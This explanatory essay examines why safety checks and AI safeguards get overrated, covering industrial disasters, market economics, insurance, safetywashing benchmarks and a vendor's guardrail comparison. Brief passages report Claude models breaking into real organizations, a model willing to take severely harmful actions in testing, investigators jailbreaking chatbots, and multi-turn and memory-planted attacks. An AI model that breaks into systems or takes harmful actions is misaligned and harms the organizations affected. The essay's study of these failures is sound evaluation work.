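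A test can produce false assurance even when it detects the fault. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the crew tested whether cement had sealed the well. Pressure rose in the drill pipe, which meant the seal had failed. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of, ran a revised test and accepted a good reading from a different pipe. Rae and Alexander use the term "double dipping" for repeating a test until it gives a favorable result. They also cite psychological research showing that people examine unwelcome results more critically than welcome ones.

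NASA's figures on foam show how missing records can be counted as evidence of safety. In a report for the flight before Columbia's last, NASA estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off a particular part of the fuel tank. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. A later review estimated the chance of a loss at about 10%, ten times the risk NASA had accepted.

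Rae and Alexander cautiously hypothesize that seven conditions encourage probative blindness, and some of these are incentives. People find fewer problems when their managers define a successful review as one that finds none, when the schedule leaves no time for repairs, or when a finding would embarrass someone who has already vouched for the system. Other conditions, such as a shortage of skilled staff or a strong prior belief that the system is safe, would exist without such pressure. Rae and Alexander selected major accidents for study, so their work cannot show how often the same conditions exist where nothing goes wrong.

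### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a British military aircraft illustrates several of these problems at once. Haddon-Cave (2013) describes the accident in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. On September 2, 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance plane, was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. The crew received fire and smoke warnings within 90 seconds of the end of mid-air refueling, and the cabin lost pressure within another minute. The pilots turned toward Kandahar, but another pilot saw the plane explode at about 3,000 feet, six minutes after the first warning. All 14 people on board died.

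Fuel had escaped into a compartment that contained a very hot air duct and had no fire suppression system. Enemy action played no part. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after two years of work. Its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the hazard, which the plane had flown with for decades, to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

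The Ministry of Defence had paid for a safety case that should have found the hazard. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for every military aircraft. Three organizations shared the work on the Nimrod's. It took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

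| Organization | Its task | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, successor to the plane's manufacturers | Identify and assess the hazards | It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| The ministry's Nimrod project team | Manage the work and deal with the remaining hazards | It put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable" |
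| QinetiQ, a defense technology company | Advise independently | It signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports |

The safety case listed the fire hazard from the hot duct as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems had left it open and unclassified. The duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the project was still under way, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The crews and engineers who worked with the plane every day could have questioned the document, but they had no part in writing it and few knew it existed. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave recalled that officials signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

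He found that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Anyone who had read BAE's reports with an open mind could have seen that it had left many hazards unresolved. The document gave false assurance because of what people assumed about it, and because BAE encouraged that assumption at the handover meetings. The project team overrated the safeguard in two of the ways a buyer can, because BAE misled it and because it did not read what it had bought.

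Incentives played a part, though the review cannot show how large. The ministry's logistics branch had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that people who wanted to get ahead had once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets. But the belief that the plane was safe came from its flying record, and many people might have held it even without the cuts. Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". He blamed structure, culture and procedure, and named individuals at all three organizations.

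He wanted to keep safety cases, which he still called invaluable in 2017, but to have the ministry write them itself, with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger rather than assume safety. Rae and Alexander think renaming an established practice would cause confusion, but they agree that a team told to demonstrate safety will search differently from a team told to find hazards.

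### High-reliability organizations and hindsight

Some organizations do dangerous work with few accidents, although accident research can make failure look inevitable for any organization with deadlines and a budget. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues studied such organizations, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear power plants. Karl Weick developed their ideas into a general account of "high-reliability organizations". People in these organizations treat small irregularities as information about the whole system and look for evidence that contradicts their beliefs. In an emergency they defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank.

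Weick describes a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the planes in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a formal ceremony. A carrier's crew works under great time pressure, so pressure alone doesn't force people to ignore bad news, and what happens to the person who reports it also matters.

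Research on high-reliability organizations has its own selection problem, because the researchers chose organizations with good records, and a good record can come from luck. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle, and it held an adversarial review before each launch. An observer at the time might well have called it a high-reliability organization.

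Critics of accident studies make a different complaint, that investigators interpret warnings with hindsight. After an explosion, everyone knows which of many alarming reports mattered, but beforehand it was one among others that came to nothing. Bosk and Pedersen (2019), in *Blind spots in the science of safety*, point to the same tension in medicine between what people could have prevented at the time and what looks preventable afterward. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, argue that researchers should mainly study ordinary work rather than accidents.

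Vaughan tried to limit the effect of hindsight by starting with documents that NASA staff had written before the accident. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that interviews after such a public event would be "distorted by retrospection". The documents helped her see why reasonable engineers accepted the damage, but she could not learn from them how often engineers elsewhere accept similar damage and turn out to be right.

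The hindsight objection is strongest against claims about blame and frequency. Haddon-Cave wrote that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230, but this is hard to know because a competent team might still have misjudged one hazard among many. The objection is much weaker against findings about the quality of a check. GS Yuasa could have discovered before any fire that its scanner could not show the defects it was meant to find. QinetiQ's approval of reports that its staff had not read would have been worthless even if the plane had flown safely until it retired.

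### Do these lessons apply to AI?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that they do. The title refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and to "area under the curve", a score for how well a model separates two classes, such as harmful and harmless requests. They argue that safety belongs to a whole system of people, software and incentives, so a high score for one component cannot establish it. They draw six lessons from past disasters:

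- Organizations underestimate risk.
- They reward growth and speed over caution.
- They cut safety margins to meet deadlines.
- They discourage bad news.
- They assume that safe components make a safe system.
- They push responsibility onto operators and users.

Kroll and colleagues argue from cases and present no new measurements of AI companies. They chose disasters in which these factors were present, so the cases can't show how much each factor raises the risk. They acknowledge that little research examines whether documents such as model cards improve safety, and they leave open whether a leading method of analyzing accidents will work for AI. They also note that not observing problems does not show that there are none.

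The incidents of 2026 support parts of the sociologists' case. Claude models reached real organizations because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company's part of the arrangement looked dangerous by itself. The lesson about operators also fits, since users of Anthropic's coding agent approve almost every request they see, which makes their approval weak evidence that an action is safe.

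Normalization of deviance describes only part of how OpenAI handled the alerts before the Hugging Face attack. The staff who let the test continue after the June 27 alert acted much as NASA's engineers did when they accepted damage they thought they understood. But the leaders who handled the July 5 compromise had never received the warning from May, so they could not have grown used to it. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy describes that failure better.

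Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not too new for traditional safety methods, and cite the reliability of large internet services as evidence. Engineers at companies such as Google set an "error budget", the amount of downtime a service is allowed. If a service exceeds it, the company delays new features, and a manager who overrides the rule faces a formal review. This works because leaders agree in advance on which evidence will stop a launch. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after very severe alerts has a similar form.

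The example also shows a limit of the comparison. An outage is easy to notice and costs the company money, whereas a harmful answer that gets past a guardrail raises no alert and often hurts someone other than the company. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, such as from regulators.

AI also changes much faster than aircraft do. The Nimrod's 30 years of flight made people complacent, but a developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has a long record to trust. People can still carry their confidence over from one version to the next, with less evidence to support it. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX, where it had key differences that Boeing did not tell pilots about.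 AI models can also differ greatly between versions. In the test that Anthropic built after its incidents, Mythos 5 was far more willing than two newer models to take a severely harmful action.

AI also lacks settled failure statistics. Investigators could compare the 787's battery failures with a claimed rate because airlines count flight hours. AI companies have no agreed unit of use or definition of a failure, so a buyer can learn little from California's figure of 80 incidents at OpenAI. Good statistics would not prevent overrating by themselves, since aviation had them and the 787's official failure rate was still badly wrong, but they let outsiders discover the mistake.

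Attackers weaken the comparison further. A fuel leak involves no adversary, but people who attack a chatbot look for requests that its safeguards miss and share what they find. A guardrail's failure rate can therefore rise even if the guardrail doesn't change. Computer security is more helpful with this problem than accident research is.

AI developers have an easier task than NASA had in one respect, because they can run the same model thousands of times and change one condition at a time. NASA could not repeat Challenger's launch on a warmer day. Developers can also plant known attacks and count how many a monitor or human reviewer misses, as Anthropic's research vendor did with dangerous commands. This tells them how often an unsafe action would pass the check, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought to plant. GS Yuasa never established a comparable rate for its scanner.

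## Why does the market not correct inflated claims?

Customers usually can't tell which vendor's safeguards are better, so a vendor that exaggerates its own usually doesn't lose business to rivals with better ones. Economists have studied this kind of market since 1970 and have reached two nearly opposite results. In one, poor products drive out good ones, while in the other, sellers reveal the truth about their products even when no law requires it. Which result holds depends mainly on whether sellers can prove how good their products are.

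### The lemons model

The economist George Akerlof set out the first result in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for a bad car. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, but a buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars keep them if that price is too low. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer even less.

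The same thing can happen with safeguards. In a hypothetical market, a strong guardrail is worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and costs its vendor $80,000 a year to maintain. A weak one is worth $30,000 and costs $20,000. Buyers know that half the guardrails are strong, but not which half.

1. Buyers offer the average value, $65,000.
2. Vendors of strong guardrails would lose $15,000 a year at that price, so they leave the market or let their products weaken.
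3. Buyers realize that only weak guardrails remain and offer at most $30,000.

Buyers would have paid more than $80,000 for a guardrail they knew to be strong, but nobody sells one. Akerlof counted lost trade of this kind as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

The result depends on how common weak guardrails are. In the example, strong vendors stay if at least 71% of guardrails are strong, because the average value then reaches $80,000. When quality varies continuously, the whole market can disappear. Autor (2004) imagines paintings worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers in his lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*. At any price P, only owners who value their paintings below P will sell. Those paintings are worth P/2 on average to their owners and ¾P to buyers, so nobody will pay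 P, whatever P is.

Akerlof's model explains why weak safeguards might take over a market, but it doesn't explain why buyers overrate them, because his buyers know how common lemons are and lower their offers accordingly. To overrate safeguards, buyers must be too optimistic about how many are strong. If buyers in the example wrongly thought that 80% of guardrails were strong, they would pay $86,000. A strong vendor would then earn $6,000 a year on each sale and a weak vendor $66,000, so vendors would have good reason to sell weak guardrails and keep buyers optimistic.

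People seem to be bad at adjusting for how common low-quality products are. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could hand decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, to one of ten AI systems. When they had no information about each system's quality, they relied on AI too much if bad systems were common and too little if bad systems were rare. They improved only slightly over the rounds. The experiment concerned accuracy rather than safety, but people get even less feedback to learn from when they use safeguards.

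### Why a safeguard is harder to judge than a car

Unlike the buyer of a defective car, a company that buys a weak guardrail may not discover the problem through use. A month without an incident can mean that the guardrail worked or that nobody attacked.

Suppose a company faces one serious attack in 5% of months. A strong guardrail misses 3% of attacks, a weak one misses 40%, and the company thinks its guardrail is equally likely to be either. After one month without a successful attack, it should be 50.5% confident the guardrail is strong, and after a year, about 56%. Even these small gains assume the company notices every successful attack. At least two of the organizations that Claude models broke into did not notice.

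Deliberate testing helps, but it doesn't reproduce how real attackers behave. *The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) uses the example of a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it beeps but can't easily check that it reduces burglaries. A burglar hired to test it might be incompetent or lie about the result, and a real burglar will look for whatever gap the hired one missed. AI developers can run far more tests than a homeowner, but they face the same problem.

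### When someone else bears the loss

Even a well-informed buyer might choose a weak safeguard if its failures mainly hurt other people. The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause poor security at least as much as bad technology does. He expected trouble when the people who could protect a system were not the ones who would suffer if it failed.

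His main example was cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and fraud eventually became widespread. American banks spent less on security yet had much less fraud, so a bigger security budget doesn't guarantee better protection. The countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap in fraud came from liability.

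The victims of an AI failure can have even less connection to the sale than a bank's customers do. If a chatbot helps someone plan a bombing, the people hurt may never have dealt with the developer or with any company that bought the product. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might be willing to spend $100 to protect their own computers, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop someone from using them to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Buyers have a stronger reason to care about failures that harm them directly, such as a chatbot leaking their company's secrets, so the market should work better for safeguards against those failures.

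A manager's incentives can also differ from those of the company they buy for. According to Anderson, managers often buy products they know to be suboptimal or even defective from well-known suppliers, to reduce their risk of being fired when something goes wrong. He gives no figures for how often this happens. Such a manager benefits from a claim that sounds credible to colleagues, whether or not it is accurate, and has little reason to investigate it.

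### Silver bullets

Anderson applied Akerlof's model to computer security and assumed, as Akerlof had, that sellers know how good their products are. Grigg doubts that they do, and he classifies markets by who can judge the product.

| | Buyer can judge | Buyer cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller can judge** | Ordinary goods | "Lemons", such as used cars |
| **Seller cannot judge** | "Limes", such as insurance, where customers know their own risks best | "Silver bullets", such as security |

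If nobody knows what works, buyers have to choose on other grounds, and Grigg thinks the main one is fear of blame. After a breach, the victim's competitors try to protect their own reputations by pointing to what it did differently. Suppose three companies each use a different security product. If one is breached, the other two can blame it for not using the products they chose. Each company can avoid this blame by buying all three products, which is worthwhile as long as they cost less than the bad publicity would.

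Once every company owns the same set of safety products, people call it "best practices". A company that tries something better takes a risk, because it will stand out if the new product fails. Companies also have little reason to drop a criticized product that everyone still uses. An industry can therefore settle on a safeguard without anyone having good evidence that it works, and a new buyer may mistake its popularity for evidence.

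Grigg presented this as a hypothesis and supported it mostly with anecdotes. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) describes a study that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from the research firm Forrester. Nearly every company in the study gave its security controls the same effectiveness rating, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. This is good evidence that buyers cannot judge their own security, but it doesn't show whether sellers can.

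AI vendors fall somewhere between Anderson's sellers, who know their products' flaws, and Grigg's, who don't. Anthropic tested auto mode and found misses that few customers could have found themselves, but OpenAI overrated its sandbox even after testing it. A vendor that believes its own inflated claims needs better tests, or a reason to run them, more than penalties for lying.

### Why sellers might reveal everything

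In 1981 two economists showed that the lemons problem disappears under certain conditions. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or make a vague statement, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterward. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Paul Milgrom reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News*, using the example of a salesman who can hide facts but not misreport them.

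With several sellers, disclosure spreads from the best seller down, which economists call "unraveling". Suppose four vendors sell guardrails that catch 97%, 90%, 80% and 60% of harmful requests, and each can prove its figure for free. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, about 82%. The two best vendors gain by publishing their figures. Buyers then assume that the other two average 70%, so the vendor at 80% publishes too. Only the vendor at 60% stays silent, and buyers can infer its figure from that.

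Autor describes this result as roughly the inverse of the lemons model. In the lemons model, bad products lower the price of good ones, whereas here disclosure by good sellers lowers the price of products whose sellers stay silent.

Unraveling depends on many conditions. The table combines Grossman's and Milgrom's assumptions with a list from *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010).

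| Condition | Does it hold for AI safeguards? |
|---|---|
| Sellers know how good their product is | Often not, as OpenAI's sandbox showed |
| Disclosure is free | Only partly. Publishing is cheap, but good tests cost money and the details can help attackers |
| Buyers can check what sellers disclose | Mostly not. A missed request raises no alert, so a wrong catch rate can go unnoticed |
| Buyers can tell whether a seller has left something out | No. They can't see tests that a vendor ran but never published |
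| Quality runs along a single scale | No. A guardrail that handles text well may miss pictures |
| Buyers know the range of quality on sale | No. The industry has no settled failure statistics |
| Buyers will pay for better quality | Yes for losses they bear themselves, less so for losses that fall on strangers |
| Buyers assume the worst about a silent seller | Doubtful. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may go on believing their hospital is above average when it publishes nothing |

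The argument is especially weak when buyers know that some vendors have never tested their guardrails properly, because a vendor with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one of those. A law that forces vendors to publish every result would prevent this, but it could also discourage testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose what it found.

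Rivalry can stop unraveling too. Dranove and Jin describe models in which two competitors both stay silent because disclosing would make them compete harder on price. They also note that cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand was less harmful, because the news could reduce demand for all cigarettes. If even the winning score would put buyers off guardrails altogether, a guardrail vendor might likewise avoid a comparison it would win.

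An outside audit could let buyers check a vendor's claim, but only if inadequate safeguards tend to fail it. Suppose a buyer thinks a safeguard has a 50% chance of being adequate, and adequate safeguards pass the audit 95% of the time. A pass should raise the buyer's confidence to about 83% if inadequate safeguards pass 20% of the time, but only to about 51% if they pass 90% of the time.

In the invented guardrail market, a buyer should pay about $88,000 for a product that passed the hard audit and about $66,000 for one that passed the easy audit. A strong guardrail costs $80,000 to maintain, so its vendor can stay in business only if the product passes the hard audit. The vendor of a weak guardrail would prefer the easy audit, and Anderson observed that vendors who pay for their own security evaluations shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

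A vendor can also mislead buyers with a hard test by running it several times. Suppose a weak safeguard passes any one test 30% of the time. Its chance of passing at least one of five independent tests is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If a strong safeguard passes each test 95% of the time, a buyer who starts at 50% and thinks the vendor ran only one test should become 76% confident after a pass. But if the vendor ran five and published the best, the right figure is about 55%, because nearly every vendor would have a pass to show. The published result is true, and the buyer still overrates the safeguard by 21 percentage points. (The vendor gains less from repetition if the tests use similar attacks, since their results will then tend to agree.)

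Milgrom analyzed a version of this problem in which the buyer has time to review only a few of the seller's results. The seller shows the best ones, and a rational buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. This buyer avoids being misled because they know how many results exist, but a company that buys a guardrail seldom knows how many tests the vendor ran. Dranove and Jin cite research showing that when sellers choose which ratings to publish, the published ratings can be biased even if every rater is unbiased.

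### Repeat business and reputation

Akerlof expected institutions such as guarantees, brand names and licenses to develop in response to the lemons problem. A brand name lets customers punish a bad product by avoiding the brand in the future. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarizes a 1981 model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers maintain high quality to protect their future profits.

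Reputation keeps restaurants honest because customers know at once whether they liked the meal. A guardrail vendor that exaggerates its product's strength risks future profits only if customers discover the weakness. Even then, they may stay if switching is expensive, and Anderson notes that customers in technology markets often face large switching costs. Frequent new versions also leave an AI product little time to earn the reputation it deserves.

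Independent tests can help the market correct inflated claims faster if people can connect the results to products. GAO's covert tests gave the four companies reason to worry about the reputation of chatbots in general, but because the results were anonymous, none could expect to win customers from the others by doing better.

Guarantees could replace reputation where quality is hard to check but failure is obvious. Grossman shows that a car seller who can't prove a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down, and that buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. This remedy suits safeguards poorly because their failures are often hidden and may cost more than the vendor could pay. Grigg found that security vendors, instead of offering such guarantees, tend to use contracts that disclaim any promise that the product suits the customer's purpose. If every vendor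 uses such a disclaimer, buyers can't use it to identify weak products.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers, which addresses Anderson's objection. Liability gives the company a reason to find out whether its safeguards work before someone else does. The stakes for AI companies are already rising. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the most serious cases went from a refund policy that a chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026.

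Liability can't cost a company more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that each year on prevention. Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof". Liability is therefore the weakest deterrent against the largest disasters, where an overrated safeguard would do the most harm.

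Insurance might fill part of the gap. An insurer that overrates its customers' safeguards will charge too little and lose money, so it has a financial reason to judge them accurately. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways insurers can improve safety: setting premiums according to risk, monitoring customers, requiring particular precautions and refusing claims from customers who break the terms. In 1894, American insurers founded what became Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, then a new source of fires.

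Insurance can also make safety worse. A company that no longer bears the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one, which economists call "moral hazard". Critics cited by Trout have found that some insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Insurers also face a lemons problem. If they charge every company an average premium, those with the worst safeguards have the most reason to buy, provided they know how bad their safeguards are.

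So far, insurers have put little of this pressure on AI companies. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap suggests that some underwriters have taken good management for granted, though it does not measure how far they overrate their customers, because the surveys asked different questions.

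Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. An exclusion protects the insurer without giving it any reason to learn which safeguards work. Insurers who want to price the risk have little relevant claims data, because agents change faster than the data accumulate. Over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a single flaw could produce claims from many customers at once. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers share incident data and base premiums partly on direct tests of each system. They think coverage worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Several of them, including the lead author, work for insurers or for a company that underwrites AI risks, and would benefit if the AI insurance market grew.

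Trout doubts that the market will cover the worst risks by itself and favors legally requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, because it would then be judging its own safeguards. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to check their safety claims. The requirement would not cover routine losses, so a hospital or bank that bought an ordinary guardrail would still have to judge the vendor's claims for itself.

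## What do the safety figures that vendors quote actually measure?

A hospital or bank judging a vendor's safeguards usually starts with a number, such as a guardrail's catch rate or a model's score on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The number can be accurate without measuring protection. Some benchmark scores mostly reflect how capable a model is, and some catch rates depend on what the vendor's own staff chose to count as harmful. Regulators have also checked a few advertised figures, and the results did not favor the vendors.

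### From greenwashing to safetywashing

In 1986 the environmentalist Jay Westerveld used the word "greenwashing" to criticize hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake but did little else about waste. By 2019, critics of technology companies were using "ethics washing" in the same way. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the phrase to European Commission guidelines on trustworthy AI that he had helped write, because the expert group had dropped its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. In July 2022 Adam Scholl brought the idea to AI safety in a post titled "Safetywashing" on the forum LessWrong.

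Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to measure how open a benchmark is to this kind of misuse. They reasoned that if a model's safety score rises whenever the model becomes more capable, a developer can train a larger model, do no safety work and still report progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, science questions and common sense, and rescaled the tests so that they were comparable.
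2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC₁ is the list of weights, the models' ability scores are B · PC₁.
3. They ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means the most capable model is the least safe.

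For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 78.7%, 62.1% |
| Recognizing what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
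| Supervising models on hard material | GPQA, QuALITY | 77.7%, 88.8% |
| Resisting older kinds of misleading text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 81.5%, 65.5%, 45.8% |
| Avoiding social bias | Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 33.2%, 28.5%, −37.3% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to trick the model | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
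| Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general ability. More capable models were better at recognizing what is ethical, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A buyer would therefore be wrong to take a high ETHICS score as evidence of good behavior, because the benchmark tests only whether a model can recognize what is ethical.

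The choice of formula can also turn a safety measure into an ability measure. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, is the sum of two parts, and lower scores are better. The first part is the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The second depends only on how often it is right. A model that always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time has perfectly justified confidence, but its score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always says it is 95% sure and is right 85% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1375. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that uses only the first part had a correlation of 20.1%.

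A warning from a benchmark's creators may not prevent misuse. One set of questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, gives the model enough information to answer correctly. The creators included these questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with ability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other prominent developers have still presented those scores as evidence of safety.

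They suggest that three incentives encourage this: companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants for safety work, and people tend to accept anything a safety team publishes as safety research. They argue this from observation and give no figures for how common each is. The correlations show which benchmarks a developer could use to mislead, but they don't show which developers have intended to mislead.

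A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capability. A hospital is better off with a model that makes fewer factual mistakes, even if the improvement came entirely from a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, but point out that the same systems can do more harm if misused. On the weapons benchmark, the most capable models were the least safe, so a developer that reported only its TruthfulQA gains would omit the greater risk of misuse.

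### The objection about slope

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarized the work on LessWrong, and a commenter called nostalgebraist questioned how it used correlation. A correlation describes how consistently a safety score rises with ability, but not how much it rises. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, score 50.0, 50.1, 50.2, 50.3 and 50.4 on a safety benchmark. The correlation is a perfect 100%, but no company could advertise a gain of 0.4 points as a breakthrough. If a new safety technique then raised the score to 70, everyone would see that the technique was responsible.

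According to the paper, a benchmark needs both a high correlation and a high slope to be useful for safetywashing, but its description of the method did not define slope. The commenter suggested reporting how widely the models' scores vary, or using the slope alone. Speaking for himself, adamk agreed that the variation in scores was a more natural way to make the point. He said the team had not thought closely about slopes and had used correlations so that every benchmark had the same measure. He also thought a benchmark on which models score almost the same would usually be hard to use for safetywashing.

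The objection means that a list of high correlations can overstate how many benchmarks are open to misuse. ETHICS and TruthfulQA are still open to it, because scores on both also rose steeply with ability.

Another commenter, shash42, pointed out that the correlations describe past models. Newer models may have been more capable and also better protected because their developers had done more safety research, and a correlation can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of that research. A researcher could also lower a correlation by choosing models with extra safety training. In response, adamk agreed that the figures did not show a fixed or causal link and called them a starting point. He would prefer to compare models trained with similar methods, and the paper recommends recalculating the correlations as those methods change.

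The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest because Ren and colleagues tested open models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than current ones. The result on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, has partly held up. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots in 2026, so those models were still not hard to trick, despite being much more capable.

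Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that benchmarks that test one reply at a time can miss an attack spread over several messages. An agent with long-term memory can also store a planted instruction and act on it in a later session. They offer a framework but do not estimate how common these failures are.

### A guardrail comparison by an interested party

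Catch rates for guardrails look more directly useful than benchmark scores, because a guardrail's purpose is to block harmful requests. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li et al., April 2026) compared four products and ranked DKnownAI Guard first on both of its measures. All 11 authors work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, which appears to make DKnownAI Guard. They call the other three "competing products" and mention earlier tests of DKnownAI Guard on their proprietary data.

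Li and colleagues drew 1,018 items at random from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests. The collections' creators had labeled every item malicious or harmful. Li and colleagues reviewed the items themselves and decided that 166, about one in six, posed no real threat to a business. They counted a product as correct if it blocked one of the remaining 852 items or allowed one of the 166. The last column of the table uses their results to show how many items each product would have caught under the original labels.

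| Product | Harmful items blocked (of 852) | Harmless items allowed (of 166) | Items blocked if all 1,018 count as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) | 838 (82.3%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) | 833 (81.8%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) | 760 (74.7%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) | 739 (72.6%) |

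The new labels raised the winner's catch rate from 82.3% to 96.5% but did not change which product came first. Relabeling can be legitimate, since public collections contain mistakes. But the people who decided what counted as harmful probably share their idea of harm with the people who built DKnownAI Guard, so the product could agree with the labels more often than its rivals did, even if every reviewer was honest. Li and colleagues do not report how often reviewers agreed with one another, and no outsider checked the labels.

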